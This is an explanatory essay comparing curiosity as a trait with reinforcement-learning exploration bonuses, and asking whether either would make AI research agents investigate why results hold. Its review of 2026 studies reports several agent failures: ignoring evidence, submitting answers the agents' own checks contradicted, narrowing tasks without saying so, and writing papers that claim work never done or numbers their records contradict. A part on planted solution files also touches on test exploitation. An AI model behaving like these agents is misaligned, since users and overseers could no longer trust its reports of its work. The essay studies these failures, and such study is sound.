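# Curiosity as a character trait and exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning: which would make AI research agents investigate why a result holds?

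## Two meanings of curiosity and the research habits in question

Curiosity has two meanings in artificial intelligence. In the everyday sense, it is the wish to find something out, which is what developers of language models mean when they try to give a model a curious character. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, it is an extra reward that the system earns during training for meeting something new or surprising. Both senses are relevant to research agents, which are language models that use tools to plan, run and report experiments over many steps. A research agent that raises a test score has done only part of a scientist's job, which also includes finding out why the score rose. It is an open question whether curiosity in either sense would make an agent investigate this without instructions.

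### Where a gain of three points came from

Suppose an agent's task is to improve a program that classifies images. The program starts at 71.0 per cent accuracy on a test set. The agent filters poor examples out of the training data (change A), trains the program for longer (change B) and replaces the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training (change C). Together, the changes raise accuracy to 74.0 per cent. If the agent stopped there and wrote its report, a reader would reasonably credit all three changes.

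Suppose instead that the agent repeats the training three more times, leaving out one change each time.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Points below the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| A, B and C together | 74.0 | – |
| Without A (data filter) | 73.8 | 0.2 |
| Without B (longer training) | 71.3 | 2.7 |
| Without C (loss function) | 73.9 | 0.1 |

Longer training explains nearly all of the gain. The filter and the loss function add 0.2 and 0.1 points, and these small differences might disappear if the agent repeated the runs with other random starting values. Each extra run is an ablation, a rerun of an experiment with one component removed to see how much the result depended on it. Without the ablations, a colleague might have spent a week moving the new loss function into another project to gain 0.1 points.

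These invented figures are tidier than most real ones because the three losses add up to the whole gain. The losses would not add up this way if the changes overlapped. If A and C both reduced the influence of the same mislabelled images, removing either one alone would lose almost none of the gain, because the other would still reduce that influence. The agent would have to remove both together to see the effect.

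An ablation shows which change mattered, but not how longer training raised the accuracy. There are at least two possible explanations. The original program may have stopped learning too early, or the test set may contain near-copies of training images that the program had time to memorise in the longer run. The agent could tell these apart by scoring the short-trained and long-trained programs on new images that have no near-copies in the training set. If the gap persists, the longer run taught the program something general. If it closes, memorisation explains the gain, and the 74.0 is much weaker evidence of general learning than it seems. This kind of test is a mechanism probe, an experiment meant to show how an effect comes about and not only whether it occurs.

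### What an outcome reward pays for

Two kinds of training are easy to confuse here. The agent trains the image classifier, and the agent's developers have trained the agent. Whether the agent runs ablations depends on the developers' training, which is described using terms from reinforcement learning.

*Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023), a lecture handout on curiosity, sets out the basic terms. The environment supplies observations, the agent responds with actions, and the agent's policy is the rule by which it selects actions based on its observations. Reward is a number that arrives among the observations and serves as the agent's target, like points in a game. For the research agent, the observations are files, logs and test scores, and the actions are edits to the code, new training runs and the final report. The policy lies mostly in the language model's weights, the numbers that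 training adjusts. The rest lies in the scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop and supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Training makes actions that led to reward more likely.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. If the developers reward the result of 74.0, an agent that stops there gets the same reward as one that goes on to run the ablations. If they also penalize computing time, the agent that investigates gets less, because it ran the training five times when two runs would have been enough.

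Outcome rewards favour investigation when understanding leads to a higher score in the same task. Once the agent knows that longer training caused the improvement, it might train for longer still and reach 75. Nagel's example of a system that gains knowledge without any curiosity is AlphaZero, a chess program rewarded only for winning. In research, understanding often does not raise the score in the same task, because the person who benefits from an ablation is the next one to use the result.

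The habit in question is that the agent runs an ablation or a probe even when no instruction, checklist or grading rule requires it. A developer can ask for an ablation, but instructions cover only the experiments that somebody thought of beforehand, and the near-copies in the test set are the sort of problem that nobody thought of.

### Curiosity as a wish for an answer

The most influential distinctions between kinds of curiosity come from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) summarises them along two dimensions. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which drives an organism towards novel stimuli and weakens with continued exposure, from epistemic curiosity, the drive to acquire knowledge. Berlyne thought epistemic curiosity was mainly human. The second dimension separates specific curiosity, the desire for a particular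 piece of information, from diversive curiosity, the general appetite for stimulation that comes with boredom. Monkeys show specific curiosity when they work at a mechanical puzzle without a food reward, while rats show diversive curiosity when they prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze even though there is nothing to do there.

Berlyne later narrowed "curiosity" to mean the discomfort of lacking adequate information, and attributed diversive exploration to other causes (Berlyne, 1970, *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article). One of his experiments suggests a possible reason. He and his colleagues showed subjects a blurred picture and let them press a key to see a second one. In preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture worked better as a reward than a sharp picture of something different. The different picture was presumably more novel, but the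 matching one showed what the blur had hidden. The effect also seemed greatest at a moderate level of blur, where subjects could begin to guess what they were seeing.

The theory that now dominates the field shows the same pattern. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Kidd and Hayden compare this account to hunger, in that a little information increases curiosity and enough information satisfies it. They also describe a study in which people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but little confidence in it. Some were willing to pay for answers they could have had for free after the session. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, define curiosity more narrowly,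 as the desire to answer specific questions that capture attention. A scientist looking at three changes and a single number is in this position, because she knows enough to see what is missing.

The research habits most closely resemble a narrower state, explanation-seeking curiosity, which *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) defines as a drive to learn how or why something is the case. The drive ends when the learner judges that they have an adequate explanation. Children pursue explanations by asking questions and by causal intervention. An effective intervention typically isolates a single causal variable and controls for confounds, much as an ablation does.

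On this account, the learner judges whether an explanation is adequate, so a poor explanation can end the search as well as a good one. A language model can write a plausible sentence about why longer training helps without testing anything. An agent could also want to know why a result holds and still design bad experiments. Liquin and Lombrozo describe complex tasks in which children aged three to six met evidence against their expectations but failed, unprompted, to devise interventions that would distinguish between the possible explanations. The children tended instead to look for positive evidence for one favoured hypothesis.

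Explanation-seeking curiosity is also selective. People rarely ask why a particular tree is 57 feet tall, for example. Liquin and Lombrozo's *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* reports three studies, with 867 participants in all, in which people rated "why" questions that others had posted on the internet. Participants were most curious when they expected to learn something and expected the answer to be useful later. Novelty and surprise also predicted curiosity, but less strongly. Novelty can therefore prompt people to look for an explanation even when it isn't what they are looking for, so it remains possible that a reward for novelty would push an agent in roughly the right direction.

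Epistemic curiosity here means a desire to know or understand something that is satisfied by an answer, and the relevant case is mostly the desire to know why a result holds. The word can be applied to a language model without implying any inner experience. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, a study of the questions that chat assistants ask their users. They count a question as curious if it looks for an explanation, tests an assumption or opens up alternatives, and they make no claim about psychological states. Only 17 to 28 per cent of the questions qualified. A model's character trait is likewise a stable tendency in what it says and does across situations. A behavioural definition is also easier to apply, because anyone can check an agent's logs for an ablation. Motives are harder to observe. As Kidd and Hayden point out, an observer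 often cannot tell whether a child or a monkey seeks information for its own sake or for some expected benefit.

### Curiosity as a payment for the unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning researchers turned to curiosity because an agent that always takes the best action it knows may never discover a better one. The simplest fix is to have the agent act at random a small part of the time, but this fails when rewards are rare. Nagel's example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player earns a first reward only after a precise sequence of climbs and jumps. By one estimate, random play earns that reward about once in 500,000 attempts.

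An exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward, is reward that developers add during training, on top of the reward for the task, when the agent visits, produces or learns something new. A prediction-error bonus grows with how wrong the agent's forecast of the next observation was. Its well-known weakness is that a screen of white noise is always unpredictable, so an agent can keep collecting the bonus by staring at the screen. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, recount how researchers responded by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which the agent's prediction error falls. The agent then gets no reward for watching white noise, because it can't get better at predicting it. Other researchers rewarded information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty.

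In the image classifier example, a novelty bonus would reward the run without B, which the agent has not tried before. It would give the same reward for a run with an arbitrary new batch size that is irrelevant to any question. A prediction-error bonus does somewhat better. An agent that expected 73.5 without longer training and got 71.3 would receive a large bonus for the run that mattered. But it would also receive a large bonus for an experiment whose results vary widely at random.

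A novelty bonus rewards whatever is unfamiliar, while epistemic curiosity about the 74.0 is directed at explaining it. That curiosity is satisfied once the agent has established that longer training was responsible for the result, and how, even if many settings remain untried. The novelty bonus fades with familiarity, whether or not the agent has understood anything. The difference is clearest in dull work. An explanation may require the agent to repeat a run it has already done several times, and a novelty bonus gives almost no reward for that. These contrasts are weaker for bonuses based on learning progress and information gain, which fall away when there is nothing left to learn and so come closer to rewarding an answer.

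The two kinds of curiosity also differ in when they operate. Developers of language models usually train a model, fix its weights and then deploy it, so the bonus exists only during training. Amayuelas and colleagues stress that ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights between training episodes, whereas curiosity has to operate when the agent chooses its next action. When the classifier reaches 74.0 in a real project, the agent can no longer earn a bonus, and its next action comes from the policy it learned in training.

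### A training signal and a disposition

The bonus is a training signal that helps shape the policy, while the trait is a disposition of the trained policy. They are therefore not competing alternatives, and the bonus could in principle produce the trait. If the experiments that received a bonus in training were reliably the explanatory ones, the agent might develop a settled habit of looking for explanations and keep it after the bonus was removed. It might equally develop a tendency to seek variety, or a habit that holds only in the training tasks.

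Nagel defends the view that curiosity is a natural desire to gain knowledge, and she also describes it as a mechanism in which surprise functions as a reward. Both descriptions fit an animal that keeps learning as it explores, so the distinction between them is easy to miss. In a language model with fixed weights, one description can apply without the other.

The same applies to character training, which also works through training signals. Developers fine-tune a model on examples or preferences that express a written description of the character they want, and the disposition they hope for may or may not result. A model could learn to talk like a curious researcher and still stop at the 74.0 without investigating why it holds. The useful comparison is therefore between four ways of producing a disposition to investigate.

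Developers could add exploration bonuses to an agent's training, expecting that an agent rewarded for novelty, surprise or learning will come to investigate. They could give the model curiosity as a character trait and rely on it to carry over from conversation into experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues propose agents that predict the results of possible experiments as they work, run the one they expect to learn most from, and revise their hypotheses afterwards. Developers could also train or require the research habits directly, without relying on curiosity, by rewarding ablations and mechanism probes or by writing them into the agent's instructions.

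## What research agents leave undone when nobody asks

An outcome reward usually gives an agent nothing for running an ablation, because the run uses up budget and seldom raises the score. The exceptions are ablations that expose a harmful component or suggest an improvement the agent still has enough budget to make.

That is a reason to expect agents to lack the habit, but only observation can show whether they do. Several studies from 2026 looked at what agents do with evidence before giving a final answer. Most measured behaviors similar to the ablation, such as testing a claim before relying on it or following up an unexpected find.

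### Untested claims in eight scientific domains

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight domains for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026). Four domains called for a known procedure: molecular simulation, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three called for forming and testing hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and working out a hidden network of resistors. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Each ran in two simple scaffolds, with a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task.

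The findings about reasoning come from 626 annotated runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, annotated them in two passes. It first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, then linked steps that depended on each other. A hypothesis with no link to a test counted as an untested claim, and evidence that no later step used counted as ignored.

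By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs. They made untested claims in 53 per cent of runs overall, and in 63 per cent in the domains that depend on hypotheses. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26 per cent. Only 7 per cent of runs contained several independent tests of one hypothesis, the study's closest equivalent to an ablation followed by a mechanism probe.

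Two runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 show what these failures look like. In one, the agent requested a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. In the other, it proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that the compound was not an isopropyl ester, but later blamed the mismatch on simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

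The averages hide large differences between the models.

| Share of runs containing (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| An untested claim | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and revised its beliefs most often, but it also had the highest rate of ignored evidence. This is probably because a run is counted if evidence is ignored even once. Claude made the most tool calls, so it collected more evidence and had more chances to leave some of it unused. The 68 per cent is therefore the share of runs in which an agent ignored any evidence, not the share of evidence ignored, and it probably overstates the problem for agents that investigate a lot.

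The annotation also has a weakness. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 runs and agreed with the model on 95.7 per cent of items, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But they were judging labels and links the model had already produced, and this kind of check catches wrong links more easily than missing ones. An untested claim is by definition a hypothesis with a missing link, so if the model overlooked some tests, the 53 per cent figure is too high.

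Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the base model rather than the scaffold. In their statistical model of whether an agent succeeds at a task, reasoning ability, estimated from separate diagnostic questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 per cent. However, they compared only two minimal scaffolds, neither of which made the agent test its claims before answering, and the statistical model predicts success rather than good habits. The result is therefore weak evidence about a scaffold that requires ablations.

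The researchers also placed part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and observations, in the agent's history before a new attempt. In procedural tasks such as training a property predictor, one or two steps from a successful run raised the agent's success rate. Early steps did not help agents identify molecules or ions or plan syntheses. In those tasks, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of a successful run, by which point most of the work was done. Seeing an example of good reasoning is evidently not enough for these agents to solve a hard problem. The experiment measured success, so it doesn't show whether agents tested more of their own claims after seeing such an example.

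The exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents because the three models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and several generations have followed.

### Solutions that agents saw and left alone

If incentives alone explained the missing habits, agents would investigate whenever doing so helped them succeed. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues created such a case in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026) by planting the complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment. They recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it then opened or used it. They call the tendency to follow up such finds environmental curiosity.

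The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix. In both, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. AppWorld contains everyday errands in simulated apps, and its solution was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The results for gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting were as follows.

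| Benchmark | Saw the solution (% of runs) | Opened or used it (% of runs) | Success without a planted solution (%) | Success with one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| AppWorld | 97.54 | 0.53 | 40.5 | 43.1 |

GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, opened the file containing the solution in about half of its runs on Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, it saw the command that would give it the solution in every run but called it in only 0.3 per cent of them. An agent trying only to maximise its score would have used the solution almost every time, so something other than a lack of reward must explain this behaviour.

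Tools and reasoning effort were two of the four things that changed how often agents followed up what they saw. When gpt-oss-120b received a dedicated file editor as well as a plain command line, its success on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 46.9 to 50.9 per cent, but its use of the planted solution fell from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, while one without has to look around. On Terminal-Bench, raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased use of the solution from 11 to 37 per cent. Most of that increase came from runs in which the agent had seen the file and would have passed over it at the low setting. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.

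Prompting helped when it was concrete. With a basic prompt on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1 per cent of runs. An instruction to explore the environment before starting raised this to 29.3 per cent. Adding the words "Be curious", with advice not to assume that the given instructions were the best approach, brought it to 30.1 per cent, a difference that could be chance. An instruction to investigate every file it discovered brought it to 37.1 per cent. The headline figure for Terminal-Bench comes from this last prompt, so it overstates how often the model used the solution unprompted. The same prompt also gave the highest success rate on the original benchmark, which had no planted solutions, at 44.5 per cent against 40.0 for the basic prompt. This suggests that exploring was useful even without a solution to find.

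Narrow training made agents less likely to follow up what they found. The researchers fine-tuned Cohere's Command A Reasoning model either on AppWorld tasks alone or on a broader range of command-line tasks. When they planted solutions in AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2 per cent against 34.5) but called the solution command less often (3.7 per cent against 6.3). They attribute this to training examples in which an expert's tools return what the expert expected, so the model learns to fetch specific information and never has to deal with a surprise. They tried three ways of fine-tuning the model to follow up its discoveries, including training on runs with inquisitive opening moves, but none made it do so more often.

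### Honesty as an alternative explanation

A student who finds the answer sheet in an exam room may leave it alone out of honesty. An agent that ignores a file named "solution" might be doing the same, in which case the experiment measures honesty rather than curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents that saw the solution but did not use it had deliberately refused it. They used GLM-4.7 to classify each of these runs into one of five categories, based on the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. They found no runs in which the agent expressed suspicion of a trap. In 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of the runs, depending on model and benchmark, the agent stated a preference for its own approach. On SWE-Bench Verified, over 96 per cent of the reasoning never mentioned the solution.

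This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the list had no category for an agent that thought using the solution would be cheating. The judge would probably have filed such a run under a preference for the agent's own approach. If so, agents openly stated this concern in at most about 5 per cent of runs. It is harder to rule out that agents had the concern without stating it, because in 44.6 per cent of the relevant gpt-oss-120b runs on Terminal-Bench, the agent mentioned the solution and moved on without giving a reason.

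Renaming the file is a better test of whether scruples about answer keys keep agents from opening it. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, a name that gives an honest agent no reason to avoid it, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5 per cent of runs, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. If scruples had been holding the agent back, it should have opened README.md more often. The effect of a neutral reminder also suggests that scruples were not the cause. When the agent first came across the file, the researchers inserted a message asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant to the task. Use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 per cent, although the message gave no permission to use it.

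Honesty therefore explains little of the result on Terminal-Bench. It may explain more on AppWorld, where the command openly offered the answer and the researchers did not vary the name. The objection will also grow stronger as developers train models not to exploit their tests, because that training will lower the score on this measure without making the models less curious.

### Anomalies and early stopping in long projects

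A research project involves weeks of decisions about what to pursue. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in June 2026, in which agents with fixed roles, such as scientist, coder and auditor, take a topic from idea to finished paper. The system can run on models from several developers, through tools including Claude Code and Codex. After thousands of rounds of work in more than ten fields, its builders listed 22 kinds of failure and the smallest intervention that repaired each one. They attribute ten of these kinds of failure to perception or motivation.

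| Failure | What the builders saw | Least remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|
| *Perception* | | |
| Anomaly blindness | A robot never touched its target in 1,280 episodes, and the system accepted every episode as normal | Constant human monitoring |
| Visual anomaly blindness | The system accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air | Constant human monitoring |
| Moving the goalposts | A tracking error of five metres became acceptable | Critic loop and constant human monitoring |
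| Plausible false attribution | The system explained poor results without finding the bug behind them | Constant human monitoring |
| *Motivation* | | |
| Premature abandonment | The system dropped an idea after one negative result | Critic loop |
| Learned helplessness | The system waited all night for a human decision it did not need | Human instructions, case by case |
| Premature convergence on writing | The system drafted a paper with key experiments unfinished | Critic loop |
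| Exploration refusal | The system kept the same method and settings after mediocre results | Constant human monitoring |
| Literature avoidance | The coder improvised repeatedly and did not read the manual | Critic loop and human instructions, case by case |
| Absence of vision and taste | The system drifted towards whatever was easiest to measure | Human instructions, case by case |

A critic loop here is a standing arrangement in which one agent produces work and an independent agent looks for faults in it. The builders list human intervention as the only remedy for six of the ten failures.

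The case of false attribution bears most directly on asking why a result holds. A search program was performing badly because its reward had the wrong sign, which made it keep expanding the worst options. When asked for an explanation, the agent gave a coherent but false account based on the program's exploration rule. It never checked that account by looking at the reward values.

These observations come from the system's builders, Sun and colleagues, who give no rates or comparison runs and whose records disagree in places. In their full list, the system can see premature abandonment and a critic loop repairs it, but a second table lists it among the failures the system can neither see nor repair. "Motivation" is also an interpretation. Sun and colleagues observe that human researchers expect first experiments to fail, usually because of a bug, and that the system has no such experience.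 An agent that wrongly believes one negative result is decisive will stop early for lack of knowledge, however much it wants the answer.

### Newer models with more time and money

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents do better when resources are plentiful. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

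The two agents chose research directions much like those of the human authors. They then rejected their own hypotheses based on small hand-built or synthetic datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it, so cost cannot explain why they stopped investigating.

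Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, nearly all the failures recurred. The August 2026 study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, but it shows the behaviour in much stronger models than those of April.

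Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in a broader survey from the same month, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built AutoResearchEval from 100 tasks based on published papers and ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on every task, with models that included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. From the 800 records they identified 45 patterns of failure, which they trace to one deficit: agents do not check their output against what they found, revise it when it fails the check, or question their approach. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations, so Fei and colleagues place the fault in the models, although they did not test whether a better scaffold could make up for it. They are also less confident in their labels for depth of thinking than in those for concrete faults, such as a report that contradicts its own code.

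The most recent of these studies, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), tested what agents leave undone even when they are asked. Scientists, most of them from United States national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a good one would have to establish. Nine agents attempted each follow-up with no time limit and with every requirement in their instructions. None of the 135 submissions met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.

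There was still progress between models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 of its 15 submissions and GPT-6 Astra on 11, though GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which makes its lead less certain. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work leniently, backtracked too little and narrowed the task without saying so. Evidently, agents told to investigate may not do so, or may not report honestly on what they did.

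### Planning an ablation and choosing to run one

An agent that runs no ablations may be unable to think of a suitable one, or it may be able to but never try, and its log would look the same either way. AblationBench, a 2025 benchmark, separates the two cases by explicitly asking language models to propose ablations for machine-learning papers, so the models need no motive of their own. The best system identified only 29 per cent of the original papers' ablations on average, or 38 per cent in a later version of the study.

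Given these scores, a model of that generation that wanted to know why its result held would still have missed most of the experiments a specialist would run. But it could have proposed some of them, so an agent that proposes none has some problem besides limited ability. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so current scores are probably higher.

Observations from 2026 suggest that the ability is still uneven. Sun and colleagues report that some agents compared models after different numbers of trials and under different normalisation rules, but treated the results as equivalent. The agents also left out control conditions, so the finished experiments could not answer the question behind them. An ablation run this way would be misleading because it would change more than the component under study.

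Agents also neglect tasks that take hardly any skill, even when they are already able to do them. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to find the solution file and run it, the agent did so in 95 per cent of runs. The coder in Agon that kept improvising succeeded as soon as a human told it to read the manual.

### Four diagnoses

Four explanations compete for these findings, and they make different predictions about an agent that stops at 74.0 per cent without an ablation.

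The agent may lack a motive. On this view, it could run the experiment and knows the question is open, but its training has given it no reason to want the answer. This fits the unused budgets and the habit of answering criticism with caveats. If it is right, the same agent should produce good ablations when asked and none otherwise. The planted solutions are harder to explain this way, because an agent with no interest in understanding should still have wanted the higher score.

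If the agent instead lacks the ability, a request will produce poor ablations. The AblationBench scores and the uncontrolled comparisons in Agon support this, as does *Into the Unknown*, where every submission failed to meet conditions that the agents had access to. However, a lack of skill in designing experiments cannot explain why an agent doesn't open a file.

Agents may sometimes fail to ask why a result holds because they don't notice anomalies, although this doesn't explain every case. On most psychological accounts, curiosity requires a perceived gap in knowledge, and an agent that notices nothing odd perceives no gap. The clearest evidence is the runs in which agents saw a solution and never mentioned it, and the robot that never touched its target. If failing to notice is the problem, a general wish to understand would change little, but a well-timed reminder would help, as one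 did when it raised use of the planted file from 37 to 53 per cent. Some agents do notice anomalies, however, including the one that wrote down why the isopropyl ester was wrong before submitting it.

The remaining possibility is that the agent simply does the task as stated. The user asked for higher accuracy, the agent delivered it, and an unrequested experiment would have spent the user's money on something else. Such an agent should respond strongly to the task's wording. The jump to 95 per cent after a direct instruction fits this well, as does the near-total neglect of the AppWorld command, which was unrelated to the task. However, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues broke explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. They may have been following the main request, to produce a paper, and neglecting the details.

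An agent can have more than one of these problems, so a remedy for one may appear to fail if another remains. An agent that became curious about why results hold but still could not recognise an anomaly might run no more ablations than before.

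## The case for rewarding novelty, surprise and learning

If agents skip ablations because their training never paid for them, the obvious remedy is to pay for finding things out. Researchers in reinforcement learning reached this idea from the problem of rare rewards, and they add the bonus to the reward for the task:

R = r + βb

In this formula, r is the reward for the task, b is the exploration bonus, and β is a weight that the developers choose. When β is zero, only the task counts. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) varied β in a simulation where a car has to work its way out of a valley. The agent explored at the expense of the task when β was too large, and the bonus made no difference when β was too small, but a wide range of values in between worked well.

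For the image classifier, r would be the accuracy of 74.0 per cent, and b would reward whatever the agent discovered about it. Defenders of this approach can argue that with the right b, an agent would learn to investigate because investigating earned reward, and nobody would have to list the experiments in advance. Researchers have proposed several versions of b, which would produce quite different research agents.

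### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a given state, such as a room in a game:

b = 1/√n

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the agent spreads its visits over the whole environment. The bonus for the nth visit is 1/√n. The agent's uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least.

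Plain counting breaks down in large environments. A video game hardly ever shows exactly the same screen twice, so almost every screen would count as new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count. They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen and compared that probability before (p) and after (p′) the model had learned from the screen once more:

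pseudo-count = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.020 to 0.030, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, as if the agent had seen the screen twice before. If the probability rises only to 0.0205, the pseudo-count is about 39, because a familiar screen barely changes the model. Seeing one screen also raises the pseudo-counts of similar screens.

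The method became famous for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which random play almost never earns the first reward. Most published agents had missed most of the 24 rooms in the first level and averaged a score close to zero. With the pseudo-count bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames of play to move consistently through 15 rooms.

The pseudo-count would at least give a research agent little reward for trying a batch size of 129 after 128, whereas a plain count would treat 129 as new. But neither count depends on an experiment's result.

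### Surprise

A prediction-error bonus does depend on the result, because it grows with the error in the agent's forecast. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a bonus of this kind in 1991, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made it work on images:

b = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and η is a scaling factor. The features summarize the screen and are hard to choose well. An agent that had to predict every pixel would keep being rewarded for watching leaves move in a breeze, whose positions it can't predict and doesn't need to. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that covered what the agent controls and what can affect it, and ignored the rest. They therefore trained a network to predict, from two successive screens, which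 action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help with that prediction, so training does not push the network to represent them.

They tested the bonus in a three-dimensional maze of nine connected rooms, where the only reward was for finding a vest, and ran each method three times. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard agent without the bonus never learned to find it, while the agent with the bonus found it every time. From 350 steps away, the standard agent failed again, and the agent with the bonus reached a perfect score in two of the three runs.

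Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They argue that dying confined the agent to a small part of the game, which it could soon predict, so it had to survive to see anything new. The agent acquired useful habits that no one had specified, which is the most encouraging feature of the approach for anyone who wants unprompted investigation. A research agent might similarly learn to debug a crashed script, because a crashed script produces no new results.

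The Mario agent got stuck at a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level. Clearing it took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, which the agent never managed by chance, so it received no signal that anything lay beyond the pit. A bonus can only reinforce what the agent already does occasionally. Language models have an advantage here over game-playing agents that start from nothing, because they were trained on text about ablations and can propose some when asked.

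*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 54 environments, with the bonus as the only reward. The version with Pathak's features earned more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although it was not trained on the points. When two curiosity-driven agents played *Pong* against each other, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

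These results may depend a good deal on how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games so that players see new things as they progress, which makes novelty a good guide to the score. In a few games where that link was weak or the agent explored badly, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. Nobody designs a research project so that the most surprising experiment is also the most useful one, and an agent could keep finding surprises without getting closer to understanding why its result holds.

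### A fixed puzzle for measuring novelty

A forecast can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. The outcome may be random, the agent may lack the information or the capacity to predict it, or the training of the predictor may have gone badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed a bonus to exclude the first two. They set up a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trained it. A second network, the predictor, learns to copy the target's output on the screens that the agent visits:

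b = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

The target's output is meaningless, but it never changes for a given screen, and the predictor can match it. A large error therefore mostly means that the predictor has been trained on few similar screens. In a small test with handwritten digits, the predictor's error on a digit fell steadily as it was trained on more examples of that digit.

The results for *Montezuma's Revenge* were as follows.

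| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the random network bonus | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier published agent in the comparison | 3,700 |
| Agent with no bonus | 2,497 |
| Agent with a bonus for errors in forecasting the next screen | 400 |

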